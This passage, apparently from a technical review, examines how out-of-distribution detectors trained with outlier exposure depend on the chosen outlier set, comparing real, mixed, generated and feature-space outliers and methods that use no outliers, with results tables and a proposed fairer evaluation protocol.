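Hendrycks and colleagues also varied the number of categories in the outlier set. They measured detection by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPR averages precision (the share of flagged inputs that are outliers) over all levels of recall (the share of outliers that the detector flags). Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common outliers are. These tests had one outlier for every five in-distribution inputs, so random guessing would score about 17%.

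A CIFAR-10 classifier exposed to 10 of CIFAR-100's classes had an average AUPR of 78.5%. With 30 classes it reached 85.1%, and with 50 it reached 85.3%, after which adding more classes barely helped. In the main experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an average AUPR of 59.2%, and one exposed to Tiny Images had 90.5%.

The number of images grew with the number of classes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so if the researchers used all of them, the sets contained 5,000, 15,000 and 25,000 images. Two other results help to separate the effect of variety from that of size. Limiting Tiny Images to 50,000 examples made almost no difference to detection, but exposing a CIFAR-100 classifier to CIFAR-10, which also has 50,000 training images, hardly improved detection. A varied set therefore seems to help much more than a narrow one of the same size.

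The 78.5% may still overstate how well training on outliers from ten classes transfers to other outliers. CIFAR-100 is one of the standard test sets for the CIFAR-10 classifier, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether they left it out of this average. If they included it, some test outliers belonged to the same classes as the training outliers.

### Distant outliers can help, and close ones can remain hard

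A varied outlier set doesn't have to look like the test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier of house-number digits using Tiny Images as outliers, then tested it on emojis and photographed letters. The table compares these tests with harder cases from the same experiments. ImageNet-22K is a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. The false-alarm rates are again for a threshold that catches 95% of the outliers.

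| Classifier's data | Outlier set | Test outliers | AUROC before, % | AUROC after, % | False alarms before, % | False alarms after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Tiny Images | Emojis | 96.4 | 99.8 | 11.4 | 0.3 |
| SVHN | Tiny Images | Photographed letters | 97.9 | 100 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 | 43.5 | 28.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 64.9 | 62.1 |
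| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | Textures | 66.6 | 91.4 | 84.1 | 49.9 |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | Scenes from 69 other categories | 61.5 | 63.1 | 87.3 | 87.5 |

The letters are stronger evidence of transfer than the emojis. Emojis are drawings, so almost any cue would separate them from photographs of house numbers, but photographed letters share much of the style of photographed digits. The classifier had already learned what digits look like from its labels, so it had features suited to this task, and both starting scores were high.

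Exposure barely improved detection in the last row, where the new scenes look much like the familiar ones, or for CIFAR-10 images shown to a CIFAR-100 classifier, even though Tiny Images contains many photographs similar to CIFAR-10's. One possible reason is that Tiny Images also contains many photographs resembling CIFAR-100's classes. The loss would then train the classifier to be uncertain about the same kinds of images it must classify confidently, and the two effects would partly cancel.

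When Hendrycks and colleagues gave the hardest training outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest test outliers but became slightly worse on noise and other images with implausible local patterns. An outlier set made up only of examples that resemble the in-distribution data may therefore leave out cues that the detector needs to catch more obvious outliers.

Changing the outlier set made very little difference in one text experiment. A film-review classifier had an average AUROC of 89.3% after exposure to Wikipedia articles and 90.1% after exposure to Project Gutenberg books, compared with 61.6% without exposure. Both sets are large, varied collections of English prose, so this result is weak evidence about narrower sets.

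### Features useful for one outlier set can hurt on another

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* examines why transfer fails, using the features of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Its detector measured how far an image's features lay from those of the nearest ImageNet class. Keeping only the 32 feature directions that best captured the difference between ImageNet and a chosen outlier dataset improved detection of that dataset, but significantly worsened detection of other outliers, such as textures and photographs of plants and animals. No single small group of features worked for all the outlier datasets.

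A second experiment in the paper trained a classifier with keyboards and porcupines as in-distribution classes and an explicit outlier class of cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the outlier class. The test was deliberately severe, because only two kinds of object represented everything else.

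The paper also tests exposure with a broader outlier set, a collection of ImageNet photographs called TIN-597. The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier from scratch with these outliers, then tested it under semantic shift, meaning on images of new classes. Exposure improved detection on most of the six test datasets but not on MNIST's handwritten digits, probably because digits differ so much from photographs.

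Exposure did more harm under covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the images look different. The test images were photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes from two other collections, and CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and heavy compression. Exposure reduced classification accuracy on these images by more than 10%. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell significantly.

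Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, had found that training from scratch with outliers slightly lowered their classifier's error on ordinary images. Both studies gave the outlier loss a weight of 0.5, so a heavier weight doesn't explain the disagreement. The outlier set might explain it, because the two other photograph collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, both contain images from ImageNet. A classifier trained to be uncertain about ImageNet photographs may have become uncertain about those collections as well. That would not explain the worse results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and the paper doesn't repeat the test with a different outlier set.

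### Apple leaves against everything else

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested exposure on a more practical task, classifying apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. All the training outliers were from ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence, of which 1,600 were used. The test outliers were cars, textures and flowers. The table gives AUROC percentages.

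| Method | Trains on outliers | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | No | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class | No | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier exposure with uniform predictions | Yes | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy margins | Yes | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Explicit outlier class | Yes | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |

(The text of the paper gives 58% for the ordinary classifier on flowers.)

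Training on a fairly small outlier set clearly transferred to all three datasets, but the choice of loss mattered as much as the outliers. On flowers, training for uniform predictions gave an FPR95 of 84.7%, only slightly better than the separate outputs, which used no outliers. The energy-margin loss used the same 1,600 photographs and reduced the FPR95 to 21.2%.

The data probably explain why the explicit outlier class was near-perfect here despite the failure with hamsters and mice. All the leaf photographs come from one agricultural collection and show the same kind of subject, whereas ImageNet-O, the cars, the textures and the flowers contain no apple leaves. A detector could therefore do very well by learning to recognise this collection's close-ups of leaves. Testing it on diseased leaves of another crop, photographed in the same way, could show whether it had learned more than that.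 Shah lists other crops among the inputs a deployed system might receive, but did not test any.

Training the classifier to make uniform predictions on outliers made it uncertain about leaves too when the learning rate was high and the outlier loss had a large weight. Training from scratch didn't converge reliably on this small dataset. Shah reports the best configuration for each method but doesn't say whether it was chosen using validation or test results.

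### When the outlier set contains familiar objects

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that classifiers trained on outliers overfit the covariate shift between datasets. They learn which dataset an image came from and neglect what it shows. An ordinary benchmark can miss this problem because it counts every image from another dataset as an outlier.

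One benchmark sorts images by content. Its in-distribution classes come from CIFAR-10, which includes dogs, so any test photograph of a dog counts as in-distribution, whichever dataset it comes from. The auxiliary images come from Tiny ImageNet, a set of shrunken ImageNet photographs that includes some of the same classes. Standard outlier exposure had an average AUROC of 88.9% on this benchmark, below the 92.9% of a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10.

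This fits the argument, but the benchmark changes two things at once. The exposed classifier learned from Tiny ImageNet to treat dogs as outliers, although the test counts them as familiar. This would hurt its performance even if it ignored differences in format. A cleaner test would remove the familiar classes from the outlier set and still sort the test images by content.

### Whether this carries over to likelihood models

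Likelihood models can learn the same kind of shortcut, perhaps more readily, because low-level features already dominate their likelihoods. This makes a difference in smoothness or compression an especially easy cue. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVPs against a single outlier dataset, and the models failed to detect a third dataset, possibly because they relied on such cues.

Extending an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* shows how a density can overfit its outliers. The in-distribution data are Gaussian with mean 0, the outliers are Gaussian with mean 2, and the model is a Gaussian with an adjustable mean $\mu$. All three have variance 1. Maximum likelihood gives $\mu = 0$, but the paper points out that AUROC is highest as $\mu$ goes to minus infinity.

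Training with the plain difference moves the mean in that direction. For a weight $\lambda$ below 1, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

$$-\mu + \lambda(\mu - 2) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \mu = -\frac{2\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

Now add a second kind of outlier, centred at −2, that the model never trained on.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Mean $\mu$ | AUROC, outliers at 2, % | AUROC, outliers at −2, % | Drop in held-out log-likelihood, nats |
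|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.67 | 91.4 | 65.3 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 92.1 | 14.5 | 2.00 |

At a weight of 0.5, the model has its highest density exactly where the unseen outliers are. A test using only the kind of outlier seen in training would show a steady improvement.

This model can only shift left or right, so it can't lower its density on one side without raising it on the other. A flow is far more flexible, and with enough data and capacity it would learn the positive difference density. This is almost the true in-distribution density if the outlier set barely overlaps the in-distribution data. In that ideal case, training against a narrow set neither helps nor harms detection of anything else, so both the transfer and the damage seen in experiments must come from how a real network generalises.

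Likelihood models may also be less vulnerable than classifiers, since they must still model all of the in-distribution data and can't rely on one cue that separates it from the outliers. But likelihood models usually train without class labels, so they lack the training on digit classes that probably helped the SVHN classifier reject letters.

In a model that doesn't classify anything, the closest equivalent to the accuracy lost under covariate shift would be false alarms. If negative training lowers the likelihood of every slightly blurred photograph, the detector will flag familiar objects whenever the camera is out of focus. The experiments with flows and PixelCNN++ did not measure this, so nobody knows how large the effect is.

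### Overlap and tuning can hide the problem

An outlier set can overlap with the test outliers by sharing individual images, object categories, or only a source. Hendrycks and colleagues removed CIFAR images from Tiny Images, which dealt with shared images. They also removed the 1,000 categories of the standard ImageNet dataset from ImageNet-22K, which dealt with both shared images and shared categories.

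The training and test outliers still came from the same project, ImageNet, although they belonged to different categories. For a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, one set of test outliers was photographs from the other 800 standard classes, and training against outliers from ImageNet-22K raised the AUROC from 72.8% to 97.9%. This result is useful to a developer whose future outliers will come from a known source, but it is weak evidence about outliers from anywhere else.

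Tuning can also let information about the test outliers into training. If developers chose the outlier loss weight with the best test score, they would favour the outliers in that test. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this by creating separate validation outliers, including uniform noise and altered in-distribution images, such as averages of two photographs, photographs cut into 16 shuffled patches, and photographs with shifted colour channels.

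An average over several outlier sets can also hide a failure on one of them. Exposure raised the CIFAR-100 classifier's mean AUROC over eight kinds of outlier from 73.1% to 87.9%. Three of the eight were synthetic noise or blobs, and on the five real datasets alone the mean rose from 73.1% to 83.5%. On CIFAR-10, the hardest of the five, the AUROC hardly changed and the AUPR fell from 34.3% to 32.6%.

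### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

The most influential outlier set in this field is no longer available from its creators. Torralba, Fergus and Freeman describe it in *80 million tiny images* as 79,302,017 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, gathered from the internet and loosely labelled with 75,062 English nouns. They took it offline in the summer of 2020, after other researchers found racist and otherwise offensive labels and images in it. In a statement reprinted by The Next Web (2020), they blamed the automated collection procedure and explained that the images were too many and too small for manual inspection to solve the problem. Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled* quotes them as saying that the dataset "will not be put back online". They asked researchers to stop using it and delete existing copies, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images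 data set*.

Hendrycks and colleagues used this collection as the outlier set in their PixelCNN++ experiment, as did Schirrmeister and colleagues in their Glow experiments. Anyone who respects the creators' request has to repeat these experiments with different outliers. If the results then differ, the cause could be the new outlier set or an error in the original work.

A substitute for Tiny Images may also be less suitable for CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10's images came from Tiny Images, so the two sets have the same resolution and much the same processing. That leaves few formatting differences for a model to use, and probably forces it to rely more on content. Photographs from ImageNet or another collection have to be shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and the shrinking method could become a cue. The published results for CIFAR-10 may therefore be unusually favourable, because few developers will have a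 huge, varied outlier set that matches their own data so closely.

### A fairer test

A fair test would measure how much the result depends on the outlier set by changing that set while keeping everything else the same.

1. Collect several outlier datasets from unrelated sources. Remove shared images and categories, and put every dataset, including the in-distribution one, through the same resizing and compression.
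2. Train one detector against each outlier dataset in turn. Choose the weights and stopping times with separate validation outliers.
3. Test each detector on all the datasets except the one it trained on.
4. Report the mean and the worst result, next to those of a detector trained without outliers.
5. Measure false alarms on in-distribution data that has changed in ordinary ways, such as images from a new camera.

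Csiszárik and colleagues trained the Gaussian version of their autoencoder of handwritten letters against digits and tested it on clothing, then did the reverse. The mean AUROC was 67% and the worst result was 58%. Without outliers in training, the mean was 73.5% and the worst result was 67%. In this test, training against outliers made the detector worse, although the same method detected house numbers very well in another experiment.

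With six outlier datasets, the full test takes seven training runs, including one without outliers, and gives 36 detection results. Doing each run three times to measure random variation takes 21 runs. Schirrmeister and colleagues needed two to eight days for each of their runs, so 21 runs at that rate would occupy a single graphics processor for 42 to 168 days. Smaller flows trained on pretrained features would take far less time.

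The worst result also depends on which test datasets are included. Adding a dataset can lower it but never raise it, so the worst results of two studies are comparable only if both used the same test datasets.

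## Can the dependence on one outlier set be reduced?

Retraining a detector against several outlier sets measures its dependence on them but doesn't remove it. Researchers have tried to reduce the dependence by getting more variety out of an existing set, by generating outliers, and by training detectors without any. Most of these experiments used classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence about likelihood models.

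### Mixing, selecting and extrapolating

Ordinary outlier exposure trains a classifier on familiar photographs and on quite different outliers, with nothing in between. Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE) fills this gap with blends of the two. Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the method as follows:

1. Take an in-distribution image $x$ with label $y$, and an outlier $x'$.
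2. Draw a mixing weight $m$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta$(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution.
3. Blend the two images pixel by pixel: $\tilde x = m x + (1-m) x'$.
4. Blend the targets in the same proportions: $\tilde y = m y + (1-m) u$, where $u$ gives every class equal probability.
5. Add the cross-entropy between the prediction for $\tilde x$ and the target $\tilde y$, times a weight, to the ordinary classification loss.

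For example, with ten classes, a blend of 70% dog and 30% outlier has a target probability of 0.73 for "dog" and 0.03 for each other class. The classifier therefore learns to lower its confidence gradually as images become less like the in-distribution data.

Two other methods change which outliers the classifier trains on. POEM selects outliers near the boundary with the in-distribution data. DivOE extrapolates from the outlier set by altering its images adversarially to make them more informative for training.

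*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier with Tiny ImageNet as the outlier set. Its figures, shown below, come from the DivOE paper. The middle three columns give the percentage of outliers that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images. The AUROC is averaged over five test sets.

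| Method | Textures | Places365 | LSUN, resized | Mean AUROC, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 59.3 | 60.8 | 53.6 | 90.6 |
| Outlier exposure | 21.8 | 44.9 | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| MixOE | 22.2 | 39.5 | 0.3 | 97.5 |
| DivOE | 12.3 | 45.0 | 0.0 | 97.8 |
| Energy margins | 33.6 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 90.9 |
| POEM | 34.7 | 57.8 | 0.0 | 91.0 |

DivOE nearly halved the misses on textures but did not help on Places365, while MixOE helped slightly on Places365 but not on textures. POEM combines outlier selection with an energy loss, and its results barely differ from those of energy margins alone, so the selection seems to have added little here.

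Ordinary exposure missed 45% of Places365 and none of LSUN. Both sets consist of photographs of scenes, so their content is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A resizing artefact that the LSUN images share with the shrunken photographs of Tiny ImageNet could explain it. If so, the classifier learned a shortcut, and mixing, selecting or extrapolating did little to remove it.

The gains were no larger when ImageNet was the in-distribution data and a broader version of ImageNet was the outlier set. Ordinary outlier exposure had a mean AUROC of 81.6%, compared with 82.0% for DivOE, 79.4% for POEM and 78.9% for MixOE.

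Too much mixing can also worsen detection. In Shinohara and colleagues' experiments on birds, aircraft and butterflies, raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 10 increased FPR95 on all three datasets, including from 1.6% to 8.1% on birds. At $\alpha = 10$, about two thirds of the blends contain between 39% and 61% of each image, so the classifier almost never trains on a pure outlier. Adding a loss term that trained the classifier's raw outputs for a blend to match the blend of its outputs for the two images reduced FPR95 on birds from 3.5% to 0.4% at $\alpha = 1$, but lowered classification accuracy from 84.9% to 79.6%. The comparison didn't include ordinary outlier exposure, so it doesn't show whether mixing itself helped.

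Shen and colleagues propose using the same outliers differently. Their method, RecOE, learns two low-dimensional subspaces of the classifier's features, one meant to reconstruct in-distribution features accurately and the other to reconstruct the features of the outlier set. The score is the difference between the two reconstruction errors, much as a likelihood ratio compares two sources. On CIFAR-10, RecOE missed 8.3% of Places365, and on ImageNet it raised the mean AUROC to 91.1%.

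Shen and colleagues also tested RecOE with a different outlier set, using 100 ImageNet classes as the in-distribution data and 800 others as the outliers. RecOE's AUROC was 80.8%, below the 85.8% of ordinary exposure, although it missed fewer outliers at the usual threshold (63.6% against 69.2%). They conclude that RecOE does not depend solely on a diverse outlier set. The reversal in AUROC suggests that its advantage depends considerably on the data, although the in-distribution classes changed too.

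MixOE can't be applied directly to a likelihood model, which has no class probabilities to blend. A developer could use the margin loss and scale the margin by the outlier's share of the blend. Blending also lowers contrast, since an equal mix of two unrelated images has about half the pixel variance of either. Ordinary flows tend to give low-contrast images a higher likelihood, so blends might make useful negative examples. But a flow trained on them might learn only to reject low contrast. None of these experiments tested either possibility.

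### Training a flow to generate the outliers

*Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* (Grcić, Bevandić and colleagues, 2021) replaced the outlier set with samples from a normalizing flow. The task was semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class, such as road or car, to every pixel of an image. The detector has to find pixels that belong to none of the classes, such as those of a cardboard box on the road.

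They trained the flow and the segmentation network together:

1. Train the segmentation network on ordinary street scenes. Separately, train the flow on small crops of street scenes by maximum likelihood.
2. Draw Gaussian noise for a rectangle of random size, and run the flow backwards to turn it into an image patch. Paste the patch at a random position in a street scene.
3. Train the segmentation network to predict the correct classes outside the patch and equal probabilities for all classes inside it.
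4. Train the flow with two losses. One is the negative log-likelihood of the real crop that the patch covered. The other is the loss from inside the patch, whose gradient passes through the segmentation network and back into the flow.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then discard the flow. The finished detector flags pixels whose predicted class probabilities are close to uniform.

Writing $x_c$ for the covered crop, $p_\gamma$ for the flow and $p_\theta(y_i \mid x')$ for the predicted class probabilities at pixel $i$ of the altered image $x'$, the flow minimises

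$$-\log p_\gamma(x_c) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{patch}} JS\big(u,\; p_\theta(y_i \mid x')\big).$$

The first term makes the patches resemble street scenes. But if a patch looks exactly like road, the segmentation network confidently predicts "road", and the second term rises. Balancing the two terms produces patches that resemble the training data without clearly belonging to any class, which Grcić and colleagues describe as lying at the border of the in-distribution data.

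$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of mismatch that never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The more common KL divergence from the uniform distribution has no upper limit. Some generated patches will look like real road, and under the KL divergence a confident and reasonable prediction on one of them could dominate training. On a validation set of large anomalies, a detector that used the KL divergence as the loss and the top class probability as the detection score had an average precision (an estimate of AUPR) of 57.5%. Using the Jensen–Shannon divergence for both the loss and the score raised this to 63.3%.

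This is the reverse of negative training. The flow supplies the outliers, and no loss lowers its likelihood on them directly.

### Generated outliers against real ones

Grcić and colleagues made the cleanest comparison with real outliers, using aerial photographs of Brasília with boats and harbours as the test outliers. They trained the same model twice, once with pasted objects from ADE20K, a collection of everyday photographs, and once with the flow's patches. FPR95 here is the share of normal pixels flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalous pixels.

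| Training outliers | Average precision, % | FPR95, % | AUROC, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from ADE20K | 38.4 | 12.5 | 96.5 |
| Patches from the flow | 44.1 | 8.8 | 97.8 |

Generated outliers did better on all three measures. However, Grcić and colleagues point out that the pasted ADE20K objects have a different camera perspective from aerial images. Generated outliers can therefore beat an unsuitable real set, but this result doesn't show how they compare with a suitable one.

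The dependence on real outliers is clearer in street scenes. Grcić and colleagues report results for an earlier detector trained on street scenes with real images pasted into them. On Fishyscapes Static, where the test outliers are also pasted objects, its FPR95 was 0.3%, compared with 15.4% for the flow-based method. On Fishyscapes LostAndFound, where real objects lie on the road, its FPR95 was 19.0%, compared with 9.0%. The earlier detector may well have learned to recognise pasting, though the two detectors also differ in their losses.

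Grcić and colleagues acknowledge that the flow's patches are also less varied than a typical collection of real images. The patches resemble lakes and forests when the flow is trained on aerial photographs, and road, sky, cars and buildings when it is trained on street scenes. Neither generator is likely to produce anything like a leopard on a dirt road, one of the anomalies in the street benchmarks, so the detector has to generalise to it from odd-looking road and sky.

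The choice of generator also affects detection. On a validation set of small obstacles, average precision was 94.9% with the flow, 80.8% with a generative adversarial network, and 81.8% with artificial features drawn from a Gaussian mixture. Replacing the flow with an older design, RealNVP, also made detection worse. Developers who stop choosing an outlier set still have to choose a generator, and they may not know in advance which one will suit their data.

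Grcić and colleagues expect that, with enough data and capacity, the generated outliers will surround the in-distribution data. But sampling from a flow can miss images to which it wrongly assigns high likelihood. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10, for example, would almost never generate the constant images to which it assigns the highest likelihood, because they take up a tiny part of the space. A flow's samples may therefore be poor training outliers for correcting its own likelihood. Csiszárik and colleagues got mixed results with variational autoencoders that generated their own outliers, which is another reason for caution.

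### Synthetic outliers in feature space

Generating features takes less compute than generating images. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS) fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and samples outliers from its tails. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) argue in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* that real features don't follow such simple distributions. Their method, GCOS, synthesizes outliers using the directions in which the features of a class vary least.

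1. Find the principal components of the features of each class, and set aside the leading ones that explain about 90% of the variance.
2. Choose one of the remaining directions $v$, or their average, and move a distance $a$ from the class mean $\mu$ to get the outlier $\mu + a v$.
3. Choose $a$ so that the outlier's Mahalanobis distance falls between the 95th and 99th percentiles for held-out in-distribution data. This distance measures how far a point is from the mean relative to the spread of the data in each direction.
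4. Train the classifier to give these outliers a higher energy than in-distribution features, by a margin that adapts to the current batch.

The percentiles are meant to exclude outliers that are too easy or too close to real data, but the outliers are still quite extreme along a single direction. If the features were Gaussian with 128 dimensions, the 95th and 99th percentiles of the squared distance would be about 155 and 168. A typical in-distribution feature's distance is spread over all 128 directions, but a GCOS outlier's distance is all along one, so the outlier would lie about 12.5 to 13 standard deviations out in that direction.

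Karzanov and Detyniecki tested the method on outliers from the same domain as the training data: digits in unfamiliar colours, unseen dog breeds, defective industrial objects, and eye diseases other than diabetic retinopathy. The table gives AUROC percentages. Dream-OOD generates outlier images with a diffusion model, and NCIS extends it with a flow.

| Source of training outliers | Digits | Dogs | Industrial defects | Eye diseases | Mean |
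|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 88.4 | 94.9 | 69.7 | 84.6 |
| VOS | 94.7 | 99.3 | 80.4 | 70.5 | 86.2 |
| Dream-OOD | 96.0 | 79.0 | 94.7 | 73.4 | 85.8 |
| NCIS | 96.7 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 92.0 |
| GCOS | 99.5 | 99.6 | 95.6 | 79.2 | 93.5 |

GCOS had the best mean, and both GCOS and NCIS improved on the untrained baseline in all four tests. A generator's assumptions can do as much harm as a badly chosen outlier set. For example, VOS raised the AUROC for dogs by 11 points but lowered it for industrial defects by 14, and Dream-OOD lowered it for dogs by 9.

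The table includes no classifier trained on real outliers, so it can't show whether synthetic ones can adequately replace them. GCOS also relies on unfamiliar inputs producing unusual values in directions where the features of familiar inputs barely vary. If the network gives an unseen breed the same features as a familiar one, GCOS can't tell them apart.

### Training without outliers

Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024), in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, train without outliers. They argue that choosing an outlier set builds the researcher's idea of an outlier into the detector. Their method fits a Glow model to the features that a trained classifier computes just before its output layer, and flags inputs whose features have low density.

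They first scale each feature vector to length one, because its length largely reflects how confident the classifier is. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, this raised the AUROC from 57.7% to 85.9%.

The table compares the flow with a simple baseline, the classifier's top class probability. The ImageNet rows use a ResNet-50 classifier. All scores are AUROC percentages.

| In-distribution data | Test outliers | Top class probability | Flow on features |
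|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 88.6 | 96.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| ImageNet | Textures | 80.5 | 98.2 |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 88.4 | 81.8 |
| ImageNet | SUN (scenes) | 81.6 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | Places (scenes) | 80.5 | 72.5 |

The flow was excellent on house numbers and textures, which look very different from the in-distribution data. It was worse than the simple baseline on the other three ImageNet tests. With a different classifier, the transformer Swin-T, the flow's AUROC rose to 92.2% on iNaturalist and fell to 92.9% on textures.

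The detector therefore depends heavily on the classifier that supplies the features. Cook and colleagues fitted flows to the features of 80 ImageNet classifiers and tested them on textures. The AUROC correlated with how tightly each classifier grouped images of the same class (correlation 0.72). This tightness was almost uncorrelated with accuracy, so a more accurate classifier does not necessarily give a better detector.

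Training the flow for longer also made it a worse detector. In one example, the AUROC fell from 96.1% after the first epoch to 84.4% after a thousand. The best stopping point came well before the flow began to overfit, so held-out likelihood could not be used to find it. The best stopping point also varied with the test outliers, the flow and the classifier.

Cook and colleagues used one epoch throughout, which prevents tuning for each test separately. But they learned that short training and scaled features work well by looking at results on test outliers such as SVHN, so a method's settings can depend on outliers even when it doesn't train on them.

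Other researchers have changed the objective or the type of density model. *Quantile-based Maximum Likelihood Training for Outlier Detection* (Taghikhah and colleagues, 2024) also fits a flow to pretrained features, but trains it with an objective based on quantiles of the likelihood. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features of a pretrained classifier to find out whether likelihood fails only in pixel space.

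Outliers can also be detected without a classifier. In Schirrmeister and colleagues' experiments, the last scale of an ordinary Glow detected SVHN well but CIFAR-100 poorly. Using the last scale assumes that outliers differ from familiar images in their coarse structure, but photographs of unfamiliar objects often don't.

### Is pretraining a hidden outlier set?

A pretrained network may have learned from images much like the test outliers. Kirichenko and colleagues' RealNVP on ImageNet features scored 73% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and close to 100% for most other pairs of datasets, but the classifier that produced those features had learned to distinguish a thousand kinds of object.

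Broad pretraining isn't always necessary, though. Cook and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier only on CIFAR-10, and the flow on its features still scored 96.1% against SVHN. Their ImageNet classifiers were also trained only on the in-distribution dataset. The extra information came from class labels. To separate cats from trucks, a classifier has to learn features that describe objects, and in a sense each class serves as a set of outliers for the others. The 96.1% can't be compared directly with Kirichenko and colleagues' 73%, because the flows, the classifiers and the scaling of the features all differed.

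Pretraining data also affect the detector differently from an outlier set. They determine which differences between images the features preserve, whereas negative training lowers the density the model assigns to particular images. If a network maps a familiar and an unfamiliar image to the same features, no density model fitted to those features can separate them. For example, Schmier and colleagues' contrastive flow uses MoCo features, which are meant to change little with colour, so it would probably be bad at detecting objects of the wrong colour.

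Pretraining is therefore a hidden source of information about outliers, and it can bias a detector much as an outlier set can. To measure this effect, researchers could remove the test outliers' categories from the pretraining data, train the network again, and see how much detection worsens. Repeating the test with the same number of unrelated categories removed would separate the effect of overlap from that of having less data.

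### What each approach assumes about future outliers

| Approach | Assumption about future outliers | A case where it did poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | They resemble the outlier set, or blends of it with familiar images | MixOE missed 39.5% of Places365 |
| Selecting | They resemble the outliers closest to the familiar data | POEM missed 57.8% of Places365 |
| Extrapolating | They resemble altered versions of the outlier set | DivOE missed 45.0% of Places365 |
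| Generating | They depart from familiar data in ways the generator can imitate | VOS lowered the AUROC for industrial defects by 14 points |
| Last scale of a Glow | They differ in coarse structure | 60.0% AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 |
| Density of classifier features | The classifier gives them unusual features | 72.5% AUROC for ImageNet against Places |

The cases in the last column come from different experiments, so they can't be used to rank the approaches. For a more direct comparison, Shen and colleagues tested detectors trained with and without outliers on the same ImageNet benchmarks. Mahalanobis++, which measures distances between normalised classifier features and uses no training outliers, had an AUROC of 94.8% on outliers far from the ImageNet classes and 81.5% on those close to them. RecOE, which trains on outliers, scored 93.6% and 88.5%.

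Training on outliers thus helped RecOE with the close cases, where features alone were least reliable, but it did not help every method. Two other recent detectors trained with outliers scored 80.9% and 82.3% on the close cases, about the same as Mahalanobis++, and were 8 to 9 points worse than it on the distant ones. The comparison is not quite even, because the detectors that used no outliers had a classifier with 68.7% accuracy, compared with about 76% for the classifiers fine-tuned with outliers.
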